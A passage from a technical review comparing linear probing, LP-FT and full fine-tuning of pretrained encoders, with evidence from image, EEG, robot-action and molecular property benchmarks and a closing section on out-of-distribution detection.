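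Here $w_\star$ is the vector of correct weights, and $\sigma_{min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the unfamiliar inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle $\theta_{max}$ is the largest between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is zero if some feature depends only on directions that the training data cover. The bound grows with $\varphi$, which measures how far the starting head $v_0$ is from the ideal head $v_\star$, through $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. Finally, $\epsilon$ bounds the error in the pretrained features.

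The example has slightly too few dimensions to meet the theorem's conditions, but still satisfies the bound. If unfamiliar inputs vary equally in both directions, the formula gives 0.24, and the actual value is 0.37.

The proof shows that fine-tuning cannot be right both on the training data and in the missing directions, where the features have not changed. To be right in the missing directions, the head would have to reach its ideal value. But the head and the encoder change together, because $vv^\top - BB^\top$ stays constant throughout training (the general form of $v^2 - b_1^2$). In the example, a head weight of 1.414 would come with $b_1 = 1.58$, and the model would then predict 2.23 on its training example instead of 1. Since training fits the training data, the error falls in the missing directions.

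As the pretrained features get closer to perfect, linear probing's error on unfamiliar data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On familiar data, the theory predicts that fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because no head on the frozen features can then fit the training data exactly.

The proof covers only linear encoders, squared error and very small steps, and the paper's evidence on whether deep networks fail for the same reason is mixed. Fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, when Kumar and colleagues chose its learning rate and stopping point using the unfamiliar test data itself. This result matches the prediction about early stopping.

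Their measurement of the features themselves is less convincing. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but those of unfamiliar images still moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear theory the features in the missing directions do not move at all.

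### Training the head first

If a bad starting head causes the damage, training the head first should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues train only the head until it fits, then unfreeze the encoder and fine-tune both. They call this LP-FT, for linear probing then fine-tuning. Others had used the method before, but not to improve accuracy under shift. It takes about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning, because training the head alone takes little.

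In the worked example, linear probing sets the head weight to 1.414. The training error is then zero, so fine-tuning changes no weights and the prediction at $(0, 1)$ remains correct. Kumar and colleagues prove the same result for any number of dimensions, but only when the pretrained features are perfect. Linear probing alone would be enough in that case, so LP-FT is needed only when the features are imperfect. Kumar and colleagues could not prove that it limits the error then.

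The case for LP-FT is therefore mostly experimental. LP-FT averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, about 1 and 10 points more than full fine-tuning. It also moved the features of Living-17 images less than a tenth as far as full fine-tuning did. On Entity-30, LP-FT scored 62.3%, slightly below the 63.2% for linear probing, although the paper describes it as the best method on all ten unfamiliar datasets. The margins of error for those two scores overlap. On the satellite images, full fine-tuning did better than LP-FT on familiar data, scoring 56.5% against 51.8%.

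*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that when the new task has little data, updating the whole model often lowers accuracy, even after linear probing (LP-FT). In one exception, LP-FT on one encoder reached 34.8% accuracy with 2% of the training data from SUN, a collection of scene photographs, compared with 21.0% for linear probing alone.

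### When freezing should win

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when their assumptions fail. They replaced the encoder for Living-17 with an older one, pretrained with MoCo-v1, that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Fine-tuning then beat linear probing on both familiar images (96% against 92%) and unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%). Fine-tuning also won when the shift was small, by almost ten points on CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of CIFAR-10.

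Changing the worked example shows why weak features reverse the result. Suppose pretraining had produced the feature $(0.447, 0.894)$, which gives the second number twice as much weight as the first. Linear probing still fits the training example but predicts 2 at $(0, 1)$, an error of 1. Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0.1 predicts 0.85 there, because it enlarges $b_1$, which happens to correct the encoder's mistake. LP-FT makes the same prediction as linear probing, because the probed head already fits the training example and the second stage changes nothing.

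Freezing should therefore work better than full fine-tuning when the pretrained features suit both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the training data cover only a narrow part of what the model will have to handle, and the alternative is to fine-tune with an untrained head. A good score for the frozen encoder on familiar data does not establish the first condition, since the fit in the altered example was perfect even though the features were wrong. A team needs at least a few labelled examples from outside its training data to check it. This condition is the doubtful one for molecular encoders, because frozen embeddings often did no better than fingerprints in the benchmark by Praski and colleagues.

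The argument also concerns encoders that developers update with an untrained head attached. It does not show that every change to an encoder is harmful.

### Newer tests on images, scans and brain signals

A later study of DomainNet found the opposite of the 2022 result. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted a vision transformer in seven ways, training on one style of image and testing on the others. Full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on unfamiliar styles, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%. The two studies used different encoders. Li and colleagues also averaged over six training styles rather than using only sketches, and reported the best score reached at any point in training. Their encoder had learned to sort 14 million images into ImageNet categories, and its features may have been less suitable for drawings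 and diagrams. If so, the result is another instance of the weak-features exception, but they did not test this explanation.

Results on medical images give more support to freezing. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, reports one team's finding that fully fine-tuned and frozen versions of the encoder UNI did about equally well on local data, but linear probing of the frozen version did better on patients from an outside collection. The review treats such failures as a possible but not inherent consequence of full fine-tuning.

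*Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) compared its own method, which trains on frozen features, with fine-tuning the same encoder. The frozen-feature method did better on every shifted dataset, whether fine-tuning updated the whole encoder or only the decoder. But that method was designed to handle shifts, while the fine-tuned models used an ordinary training loss, so freezing may explain only part of the difference.

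The most detailed recent comparison uses EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice*, Kokate, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested five pretrained encoders on five tasks, with several ways of matching the electrodes to each encoder. In 28 of 109 combinations, full fine-tuning was more than one percentage point worse than training on the frozen encoder.

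The losses depended strongly on the encoder. EEGPT lost accuracy in 19 of 24 combinations, falling from 53.6% to 34.0% on a task that involved imagining movements. CBraMod, which is about equally flexible in the electrode layouts it accepts, gained accuracy in 19 of 25. BENDR gained 17 points on average and never got worse, but its frozen features had done no better than chance on the four-class tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose. This fits the condition about good features.

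Kokate and colleagues attribute the losses to feature distortion. They did not measure how the features changed or try LP-FT, and they used the same fine-tuning learning rate for every encoder. A rate that suits CBraMod may be too high for EEGPT. Testing LP-FT and a few lower learning rates on EEGPT would help separate the two explanations.

### New heads on robot models

Robotics developers often face the untrained-head problem when they build vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They often attach a new action head to a model pretrained on images and text. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that gradients from a new, randomly initialised head can harm the pretrained part. It proposes blocking those gradients, but only if the pretrained part also learns to predict actions through its own text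 output, because it otherwise couldn't adapt to the robot's task.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the LP-FT experiment on such a model in *APT*. They first trained the action head on a frozen vision-language model, then either kept blocking the head's gradients from reaching the vision-language model or trained everything together. The table gives success rates in simulated pick-and-place tasks.

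| Training method | Seen objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together from the start | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Gradients blocked throughout | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Head first, gradients still blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Head first, then everything | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Blocking gradients alone made little difference on unseen objects and was much worse on unseen containers. Training the head first helped in every case. Then updating the pretrained model improved results further on unseen objects, but results were slightly worse in unseen surroundings.

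The result supports the claim that a well-prepared head matters more than freezing. But the first stage also hid the instructions from the head, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of feature distortion. Xu and colleagues hid them because each recording pairs many images with a single instruction, which could teach the head to ignore language. Hiding the instructions may account for some of the benefit, and a first stage that included them would show how much.

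*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) also found that action heads initialised from the pretrained model's weights beat randomly initialised ones in each matched comparison on LIBERO-Plus, a robot benchmark. The pretrained heads directed about four times as much attention to the instruction. These results do not establish how much of the advantage comes from a less damaged encoder and how much from a better head.

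Training on a side task can also harm performance on the main task. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a head that predicts where a robot's gripper will next touch something. When this head's gradients reached the pretrained model, the success rate was 85.5%, compared with 93.1% without the head. Blocking only those gradients, while still fine-tuning everything for the robot's main task, avoided the drop. The test used a standard benchmark with no deliberate shift, so an extra head can do this harm even on familiar inputs.

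### Revisions to the theory

Real pretrained encoders usually lack something that the new task needs, and a frozen encoder cannot learn it. Boursier and Flammarion (2026) study this case in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The correct answer is the sum of $m+1$ features, and pretraining has found $m$ of them. The remaining hidden unit starts small and points in a random direction.

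Linear probing cannot learn the missing feature, and it gives the existing features the wrong weights because they partly compensate for the missing one. The correct weight for each is 1, but with 20 orthogonal pretrained features and unlimited data, probing gives each a weight of about 1.04. When LP-FT then unfreezes the encoder, these weights must come back down, and the pretrained features shift along with them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT only delays distortion. In their simulation, LP-FT did well at first but then deteriorated, ending with distortion comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

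One proposal is to train the encoder much more slowly than the head, so that the head can readjust almost at once whenever the encoder changes. The small unused unit turns quickly towards the missing feature, because a unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to its squared length, while the larger pretrained units hardly move. The proof shows that the number of examples needed grows only with the input dimension $d$, whereas learning all the features from scratch takes at least on the order of $m \times d$ examples. It assumes that the old features were learned perfectly and are at right angles to one another, and that $d$ is large compared with $m^2$. Simulations without the right-angle assumption gave similar results.

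A penalty for moving the encoder's weights away from their pretrained values also worked well in the simulation. This conflicts with the 2022 experiments on Living-17, where Kumar and colleagues found LP-FT better than either a penalty or a faster-learning head. In the simulation, an entire feature was missing and the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, while Living-17 tests a real shift with features that were already good. A team that can't tell which case it is in would have to try all three methods.

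*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the outcome to the scale of the network's weights before pretraining. The paper analyses a simple network in which each input has its own pair of weights, one per layer. If the earlier layer starts with small weights relative to the later one, the network can both reuse and refine its pretrained features during fine-tuning. With other starting scales, it may keep the features fixed or ignore what it learned in pretraining. Experiments with image networks and small transformers agreed with the analysis, but they measured accuracy on the new task and not under a further shift. Someone who downloads a pretrained encoder can still choose the scale of the new head, but not the weights from which pretraining started.

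More pretraining does not reliably protect against this either. Kumar and colleagues expected the advantage of freezing to grow as pretrained features improved. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found a related effect in language models. Longer pretraining made the weights more sensitive to later updates, and could leave a model worse after fine-tuning than one with less pretraining. So an encoder can have better features and also be easier to damage during fine-tuning.

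## Frozen molecular encoders against full fine-tuning

Kumar and colleagues found that a head trained on frozen features usually beat full fine-tuning on unfamiliar images. With molecules, full fine-tuning mostly does better. The main evidence is *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which benchmarks eight training methods on six pretrained models and twelve property datasets.

Eight of the datasets have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The score for these is the AUROC for ranking positive molecules above negative ones, written here as AUC and given as a percentage. The other four have numerical labels: solubility in water, lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water), potency against the malaria parasite, and the efficiency of solar-cell materials. The score for these is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. Liu and colleagues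 split each dataset at random, by scaffold and by size. They also repeated most of the tests with only 50, 100 or 500 training molecules.

Three of the models are self-supervised, meaning they were pretrained without property labels. Mole-BERT learned to fill in hidden atoms and to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same molecule. GraphMAE learned to reconstruct hidden atom features, and MoleculeSTM learned to match molecules with written descriptions. The other three had supervised pretraining, in which they learned to predict known properties. One of them, Graphium-Toy, learned to predict quantum-chemical properties, toxicity test results and a score related to solubility.

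### Options between freezing and full fine-tuning

Surgical fine-tuning updates the head and one layer of the encoder. Mole-BERT and Graphium-Toy have five layers each, and Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose which layer to update.

WiSE-FT first fine-tunes the whole model, then mixes each encoder weight with its pretrained value:

$$\theta_{mix} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{ft}$$

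The encoder is the pretrained one at $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned one at $\alpha = 1$. Mixing needs no further training, so a team can try many values of $\alpha$ quickly. The head keeps its weights from fine-tuning, although the mixed encoder gives it slightly different features.

A method called L²-SP instead adds a penalty during training, $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Liu and colleagues show that this also mixes old and new weights, but in proportions that depend on how much each weight matters. If $\lambda$ is the curvature of the training loss in some direction, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values, then in that direction

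$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\delta}\,\theta_{ft} + \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\theta_0.$$

Suppose a weight was 1 after pretraining and would be 3 after full fine-tuning. WiSE-FT with $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 2. With L²-SP and $\delta = 1$, the weight ends at 2.8 if the loss depends on it strongly ($\lambda = 9$) but at 1.2 if the loss hardly depends on it ($\lambda = 1/9$). The derivation assumes a quadratic loss, so it holds only roughly for real networks.

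Feature-map penalises changes in the embeddings instead of the weights, by adding $\frac{\delta}{2}\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i)-f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\rVert^2$ to the loss. The sum covers only the training molecules, so the embeddings of unfamiliar molecules can still change. The last two methods are LP-FT, which trains the head before the rest of the model, and BSS, which suppresses the directions in which the embeddings vary least.

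### Linear probing falls behind

The table gives the average AUC over the eight classification datasets, with all the training data.

| Method | Mole-BERT, scaffold | Mole-BERT, size | Graphium-Toy, scaffold | Graphium-Toy, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 73.8 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Linear probing | 71.5 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 69.2 |
| Surgical | 73.3 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 74.4 |
| LP-FT | 72.6 | 71.8 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
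| WiSE-FT | 73.6 | 72.3 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| L²-SP | 73.1 | 71.2 | 70.0 | 67.0 |
| Feature-map | 71.6 | 69.4 | 75.5 | 70.7 |
| BSS | 73.3 | 71.6 | 70.3 | 67.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that linear probing is consistently the worst method for self-supervised models, even under distribution shift. With Mole-BERT, linear probing has the lowest average on both splits. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) also doesn't produce the large gains it did on unfamiliar images.

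For classification, though, most of the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning comes from a single dataset on each split. Leaving out ClinTox, which covers toxicity in clinical trials, shrinks the gap on the scaffold split from 2.3 points to 1.0. Leaving out BACE, a set of enzyme inhibitors, shrinks the gap on the size split from 2.8 points to 0.5. On ClinTox under size shift, the frozen encoder scored higher than the fine-tuned one, at 76.1 against 72.8.

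The numerical properties give a clearer result. These are the errors on the size split:

| Property | Mole-BERT, frozen | Mole-BERT, fully fine-tuned | Graphium-Toy, frozen | Graphium-Toy, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 2.07 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Malaria potency | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Solar-cell efficiency | 2.38 | 1.89 | 2.25 | 1.91 |

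Solubility is on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 2.07 means a prediction is off by a factor of about 118, and an error of 1.42 by a factor of about 26. The one exception for Mole-BERT is malaria potency on the scaffold split, where the frozen encoder had an error of 1.11 and the fine-tuned one 1.15.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of task to the level of detail each requires. Recognising a few harmful fragments may be enough to classify a molecule as toxic, but its exact solubility depends on charge, flexibility and hydrogen bonding. The choice of metric probably contributes too. If a head ranks molecules correctly but on the wrong scale, its AUC is unaffected but its root-mean-square error can be large.

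Part of the gap at small training sizes may also come from poorly trained heads. All methods trained for 100 passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32, which is only 200 updates for 50 molecules. At that size, the frozen encoder's solubility error on the random split was 2.65, while the solubility values have a standard deviation of only about 2.1. Always predicting the average would have been more accurate, which suggests that the head had not finished learning even the average.

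This objection doesn't apply to the solar-cell dataset, which has almost 30,000 molecules. A head trained on most of them gets tens of thousands of updates, yet the error on the scaffold split was still 2.01 with the encoder frozen, against 1.38 after full fine-tuning. Evidently, a linear head can't predict this property well from the frozen Mole-BERT embedding.

Full fine-tuning of MoleculeSTM also outscored linear probing without any deliberate shift. On random splits, the average AUC was 81.7 for fine-tuning and 73.1 for linear probing. On scaffold splits, the scores were 70.8 and 65.7. Fine-tuning lost more AUC under the scaffold shift, as expected from the feature-distortion argument, but its lead on random splits was large enough that it still scored higher.

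### Supervised pretraining changes the pattern

How much freezing raises Graphium-Toy's error depends on how closely the new task resembles its pretraining tasks. Freezing raised the solubility error on the size split by only 4%, compared with 46% for Mole-BERT. On the solar-cell data, which have no close counterpart in Graphium-Toy's pretraining, freezing raised the error by 18%. The frozen Graphium-Toy encoder predicted solubility with a lower error than the fully fine-tuned Mole-BERT (1.12 against 1.42), although the two have the same architecture.

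The best methods for Graphium-Toy preserve most of what the model learned in pretraining. Surgical fine-tuning has the highest average AUC on both shifted splits. Feature-map comes second on the scaffold split and has the best average rank there on the numerical properties. For self-supervised models with few labels, Liu and colleagues instead recommend mixing weights, with WiSE-FT for classification and L²-SP for numerical properties. With 50 training molecules and a scaffold split, WiSE-FT raised Mole-BERT's average AUC from 59.5 to 62.9.

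The advantage of surgical fine-tuning is less certain than it appears in the table. Surgical fine-tuning had five chances to do well on each dataset, one for each layer, while full fine-tuning had a single setting. Some of the published figures also look wrong. Surgical and full fine-tuning of Graphium-Toy have identical errors, to three decimals, on lipophilicity and solar-cell efficiency under both shifts, which is very unlikely for two different methods. The classification scores for a larger model, Graphium-Large, exactly repeat those of Graphium-Toy, with its scaffold results relabelled as random-split results, so they add no independent evidence.

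Liu and colleagues report that with 50 or 100 labels, linear probing of supervised models beats full fine-tuning on random and scaffold splits, but not on size splits. Graphium-Toy's classification scores mostly fit this pattern. With 50 labels, probing scored 66.9 on scaffold splits, compared with 63.7 for fine-tuning, and 54.6 on size splits, compared with 58.8. But with 100 labels on random splits, probing scored 70.3 and fine-tuning scored 71.5. The team suggests that under size shift, the head overfits to a relationship between features and labels that holds only for molecules of a certain size.

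These small-data tests used more labels than their names suggest. Liu and colleagues cut the training sets to 50 molecules but kept the validation sets at full size and used them to choose which version of each model to keep. This matters most for DWiSE-FT, their own extension of WiSE-FT, which learns a separate $\alpha$ for each layer from the validation labels. With 50 training molecules, it cut Mole-BERT's solubility error on the size split to 1.49, while the best of the other methods reached 2.37. If the validation set held even a tenth of the 1,128 solubility measurements, DWiSE-FT had labels for about 113 more molecules, over twice the 50 used for training. The comparison would be fairer if the other methods could also train on those labels.

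### Fingerprints as a yardstick

Fingerprints help show whether an embedding lacks useful information or merely makes it hard to extract. The usual choice is the Morgan fingerprint, also known as ECFP. To compute one, a program gives each atom a number based on its element, charge and number of bonds. It then combines each atom's number with those of its neighbours to get a new number that describes a larger fragment. Two rounds capture everything within two bonds of each atom. The program then assigns each fragment number to a position in a list of, say, 2,048 bits and sets that bit to 1.

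In ethanol (CCO), the fingerprint's first step gives three numbers, one for each heavy atom. The second step describes the end carbon with its neighbour, the middle carbon with both neighbours, and the oxygen with its neighbour. A graph network passes information between neighbours in much the same way, but it learns how to combine that information, while the fingerprint uses a fixed rule. The fingerprint therefore records individual fragments whether or not they mattered in pretraining.

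In their ICML study of nine drug properties, Wijaya and Babaei found that Morgan fingerprints outperformed frozen embeddings by a wider margin as the training set grew from 10 to 1,000 molecules. With only 10 molecules, even fingerprints did not beat predicting the training average on any of the nine properties.

Partial least squares, the projection that closed most of the gap at small training sizes, weights each number in the embedding by how strongly it varies with the property and adds the weighted numbers into one new feature. It then repeats the process on what remains, so a regressor has to fit only a few features instead of hundreds of raw numbers. Hard-to-find information can't explain the whole gap, because more labels should make it easier to find, but the gap grew instead. The embeddings probably also lack details that fingerprints retain, at least in a form that simple regressors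 can use.

Fine-tuning seems to change this ranking. Using 50 to 500 training molecules, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned Mole-BERT outperformed boosted decision trees on fingerprints in almost every setting. The two studies used different models and properties, so the change may not be due to fine-tuning alone.

Frozen embeddings sometimes outperform Morgan fingerprints. *Informing Acquisition Functions via Foundation Models for Molecular Discovery* (2025) used frozen embeddings to choose which molecule to test next. The best embedding for each dataset beat the fingerprints on five of six datasets, and the average embedding beat them on four. The five-of-six result is somewhat generous, because a chemist would have to know in advance which embedding would be best.

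In *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA*, Kulczykowski and Łabędzki measured what pretraining adds to frozen features. LeJEPA trains an encoder to make the embeddings of related views of an input predictable from one another, while keeping the embeddings well spread out. On HIV data, a probe on the frozen pretrained encoder had an AUC of 0.788, compared with 0.665 for an untrained encoder. After fine-tuning, pretraining no longer made a reliable difference. On antibiotic data, pretraining seemed to help under one scaffold split, but the effect disappeared over five splits.

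Whether frozen embeddings outperform fingerprints depends on the test data. With both representations cut to 128 dimensions, fingerprints did better on the validation molecules (0.799 against 0.782) but worse on test molecules with new scaffolds (0.759 against 0.788). The embeddings stopped improving at about 16 to 32 effective dimensions, while fingerprints kept improving up to 1,024 bits. Combining a shortened embedding with a 1,024-bit fingerprint raised the AUC from 0.805 to 0.832. An untrained encoder added nothing, so pretraining had supplied something that the fingerprint lacked. A team with a frozen encoder can try this combination with little computation before it considers fine-tuning.

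### Earlier layers and richer readouts

An earlier layer of a frozen encoder may give better features than the last layer, because the last is closest to the pretraining task. Pinto (2025), in *Unlocking Chemical Insights*, tested every layer of five encoders on 22 tasks about how the body absorbs, processes and tolerates drugs, all with scaffold splits. An earlier layer beat the last one in 81% of encoder-task pairs. The average gain was 5.4%, and the largest was 28.6%. Fine-tuning each encoder up to the chosen layer and discarding the later layers beat fine-tuning the complete encoder by 8.5% on average.

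The 81% is weak evidence that earlier layers are better, because it compares the last layer with whichever earlier layer did best on the test data. The encoders have 12, 15, 5, 5 and 4 layers. If only chance separated an encoder's layers, the last of 12 would come first one time in 12. Averaged over the five encoders, an earlier layer would come first 84% of the time. The size of the gains is better evidence, but choosing the best of many scores inflates that too. Choosing the layer with validation data and then testing it once would give a fair estimate.

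Pinto also found that layers that did well when frozen tended to do well after fine-tuning, though no single depth was best for every encoder or task. A team can therefore compare layers on stored embeddings with little compute, then fine-tune only the most promising one.

How a model combines its atom vectors into one embedding also matters. In *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026), a learned way of combining them on top of a frozen Uni-Mol encoder cut linear-probe error on all 12 quantum-chemical properties tested, by 22% to 92%. The encoder had evidently computed useful information that its standard embedding left out or made hard to extract.

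In *Rem3Di*, Wedig, Burton and colleagues (2026) froze an atomistic model and trained a second network to combine its atom vectors. They scored each variant from 0 (the worst on a task) to 1 (the best) and averaged the scores over 12 drug-related tasks. The second network scored 0.63 when pretrained and then frozen, the same as averaging the atom vectors. Training it further on each task raised the score to 0.96. The paper calls this full fine-tuning, but the atomistic model stayed frozen. On the smallest classification datasets, the extra training could make predictions worse.

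The type of head can matter too. *A Strong Baseline for Molecular Few-Shot Learning* uses a quadratic head based on Mahalanobis distance. The head's decision boundaries can be curved, unlike a linear head's, and it needs no access to the encoder's weights. It was highly competitive with more elaborate methods. Poor results from a linear probe are therefore weak evidence that a frozen encoder lacks the necessary information.

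### Very small training sets

In a comparison from October 2026, freezing the encoder worked best when labels were few. Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*, tested eleven chemical models on the energy of a molecule's lowest empty electron orbital. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. With 100 labelled molecules, the best head on a frozen encoder reached 0.72, better than either full fine-tuning or LoRA, a type of in-line adapter. With more labels, adapting the encoder helped, and the best LoRA models reached 0.91 with 1,000 molecules and 0.97 with 10,000.

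The training settings may explain much of the disagreement with *RoFt-Mol*. Ostarkov and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate in *RoFt-Mol*, although they also had to train a new head from scratch. For the frozen encoders, they tried seven kinds of head and kept the best on validation data. This set-up favours freezing. *RoFt-Mol* trained the heads only briefly and did not tune their training settings, which favours fine-tuning. Ostarkov and colleagues also used only random splits, so their result does not show which approach works better on unfamiliar molecules.

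Both approaches lost to a general-purpose language model. With 60 labelled molecules in its prompt and no fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.85 on the same property. It beat the best chemical model on five of six tasks, losing only on BACE. The language models often did well even after the team shuffled the example labels, so they may have relied on memorised values from these public datasets or on general knowledge of chemistry. If they used general knowledge, their advantage would carry over to new molecules.

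### The assumption that fails

The case for freezing assumes that one head on the pretrained features could predict well for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For many self-supervised molecular models, no linear head seems to do this. Linear probes do badly even on random splits, where there is no distribution shift. Fine-tuning may still distort the features, but this does little harm if they were poor to begin with, and the encoder learns useful new ones.

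The linear theory's second assumption is that training leaves some input directions untouched, so the encoder improves only for familiar inputs. This assumption may also be weaker for molecules, because those with new scaffolds consist largely of the same atoms, bonds and small groups as the training molecules. What an encoder learns about a carbonyl group in one ring system could well improve its features for another. However, *RoFt-Mol* did not measure how far the features of familiar and unfamiliar molecules moved.

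*BOOM* gives separate evidence that pretraining does not reliably produce features that work beyond the training data. It tested 15 models on molecules with unusually high or low property values. None generalised strongly across all tasks, and even the best had an average error three times as large on these molecules as on familiar ones. For three models that process molecules as text, self-supervised pretraining reduced the error on familiar molecules (by 31% for ChemBERTa, 35% for MoLFormer and 12% for Regression Transformer) but made almost no difference to the error on unfamiliar ones.

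Supervised pretraining helped in *BOOM* only when the tasks were related. *BOOM* pretrained a graph network on one quantum-chemical property and fine-tuned it on another, using the same set of molecules. Errors on extreme values fell when the two properties were strongly correlated and rose when their correlation was below 0.35. This agrees with the Graphium-Toy results, where freezing hurt performance least on properties close to the pretraining tasks. A team deciding whether to freeze an encoder should therefore check which properties it was pretrained on, as well as how many molecules.

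### Weak predictors can still be good detectors

Features too weak to predict a property may still be enough to recognise an unfamiliar molecule, because the two tasks need different information. Predicting a property $y$ from an embedding $h$ requires estimating its expected value, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid h]$, while detecting an unfamiliar molecule requires estimating how common $h$ is among unfamiliar molecules relative to familiar ones, $p_{out}(h)/p_{in}(h)$.

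Suppose an embedding contains only the number of atoms. The familiar molecules have 10 to 20 atoms, the unfamiliar ones have 25 to 35, and half the molecules of every size are active. A detector can separate the two groups perfectly, but no head can predict activity better than chance. If the embedding instead contained only whether a molecule is active, a head could predict activity perfectly, but a detector could not separate the groups better than chance.

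Something like the first case may occur in *RoFt-Mol*. On BACE under size shift, the head on frozen Mole-BERT features had an AUC of 47.2, slightly worse than guessing. It might still be easy to tell from the same features that the test molecules differ in size from the training molecules. Mole-PAIR detected size shifts almost perfectly using two other frozen encoders, one of which, Uni-Mol, had self-supervised pretraining.

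Good predictions may not guarantee good detection either. On HIV data with a scaffold split, frozen Mole-BERT predicted activity as well as its fully fine-tuned version, with an AUC of 77.2 against 77.0. But Mole-PAIR was only moderately good at detecting new scaffolds in HIV data with either of its encoders. This is only a hint, because Mole-PAIR's encoders differ from Mole-BERT.

In *BOOM*, many models grouped the molecules with extreme property values together but gave them predictions near the edge of the training range instead of beyond it. The predictions placed these molecules at the high or low end without showing how far out they were. A familiar molecule near that edge gets almost the same prediction, so the prediction alone could not serve as a warning that a molecule is outside the range. These models were trained on the task, so the result does not directly concern frozen features.

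Fine-tuning could even make unfamiliar molecules harder to detect. Cintas, Das and colleagues found in *Characterizing pre-trained and task-adapted molecular representations* that fine-tuning condenses the information in an embedding. For each of three tasks, they took the 120 embedding elements, out of about 700, most commonly tied to a property. Only 11 were shared by all three tasks, while about 70 to 80 were unique to each. An encoder that concentrates on one property may lose details that would have marked a molecule as unfamiliar. This evidence is indirect because the elements concern known properties, not unfamiliar molecules.

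A direct test would measure prediction and detection with the same encoder on the same molecules, before and after fine-tuning. *RoFt-Mol* already has the encoders, the splits and the fine-tuned models, so the main addition would be a detector trained on each set of embeddings. The test would also need the controls missing from the Mole-PAIR experiments: a detector trained on plain fingerprints, matched atom counts, and kinds of unfamiliar molecule that the detector did not see in training.

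If frozen features turn out to be better for detection, a team could use a fine-tuned copy of the encoder for predictions and the original for warnings. One warning head could then serve many properties, but each new molecule would have to go through two encoders. The warnings could also miss errors that fine-tuning introduces. For example, two molecules might get the same warning score even though the fine-tuned model predicts only one correctly. The test should therefore also check whether the flagged molecules are the ones the fine-tuned model gets wrong.

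## Detecting unfamiliar images and text without fine-tuning

Researchers have compared frozen and fine-tuned encoders as detectors of unfamiliar inputs more directly for images and text than for molecules. They disagree mainly about hard cases, where the unfamiliar inputs closely resemble the familiar ones.

### Near and far unfamiliar inputs

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 categories, such as sunflowers, turtles and buses. For a classifier trained on it, pictures of house numbers are "far" unfamiliar inputs because they look nothing like the training images. Photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten other categories such as automobiles and frogs, are "near" ones. By 2021, several detectors had an AUROC close to 0.99 on the house numbers, but the best AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.85.

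Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 0.96 in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned all of it on CIFAR-100. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. When they tried the task themselves on 3,780 images, they also got 0.96. Some of the remaining errors come from the data, since many vans are labelled "automobile" in CIFAR-10 while similar ones are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100.

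Fine-tuning alone was not enough. A convolutional network pretrained on the same photographs reached only 0.817 after fine-tuning, and a larger version reached 0.901.

The evidence that fine-tuning was necessary is thinner than the headline result. For the frozen transformer without any example outliers, Fort and colleagues show only a plot of three classes, in which the outlier scores do not separate well. Their numerical comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned encoders all involve a small classifier trained with some labelled outliers:

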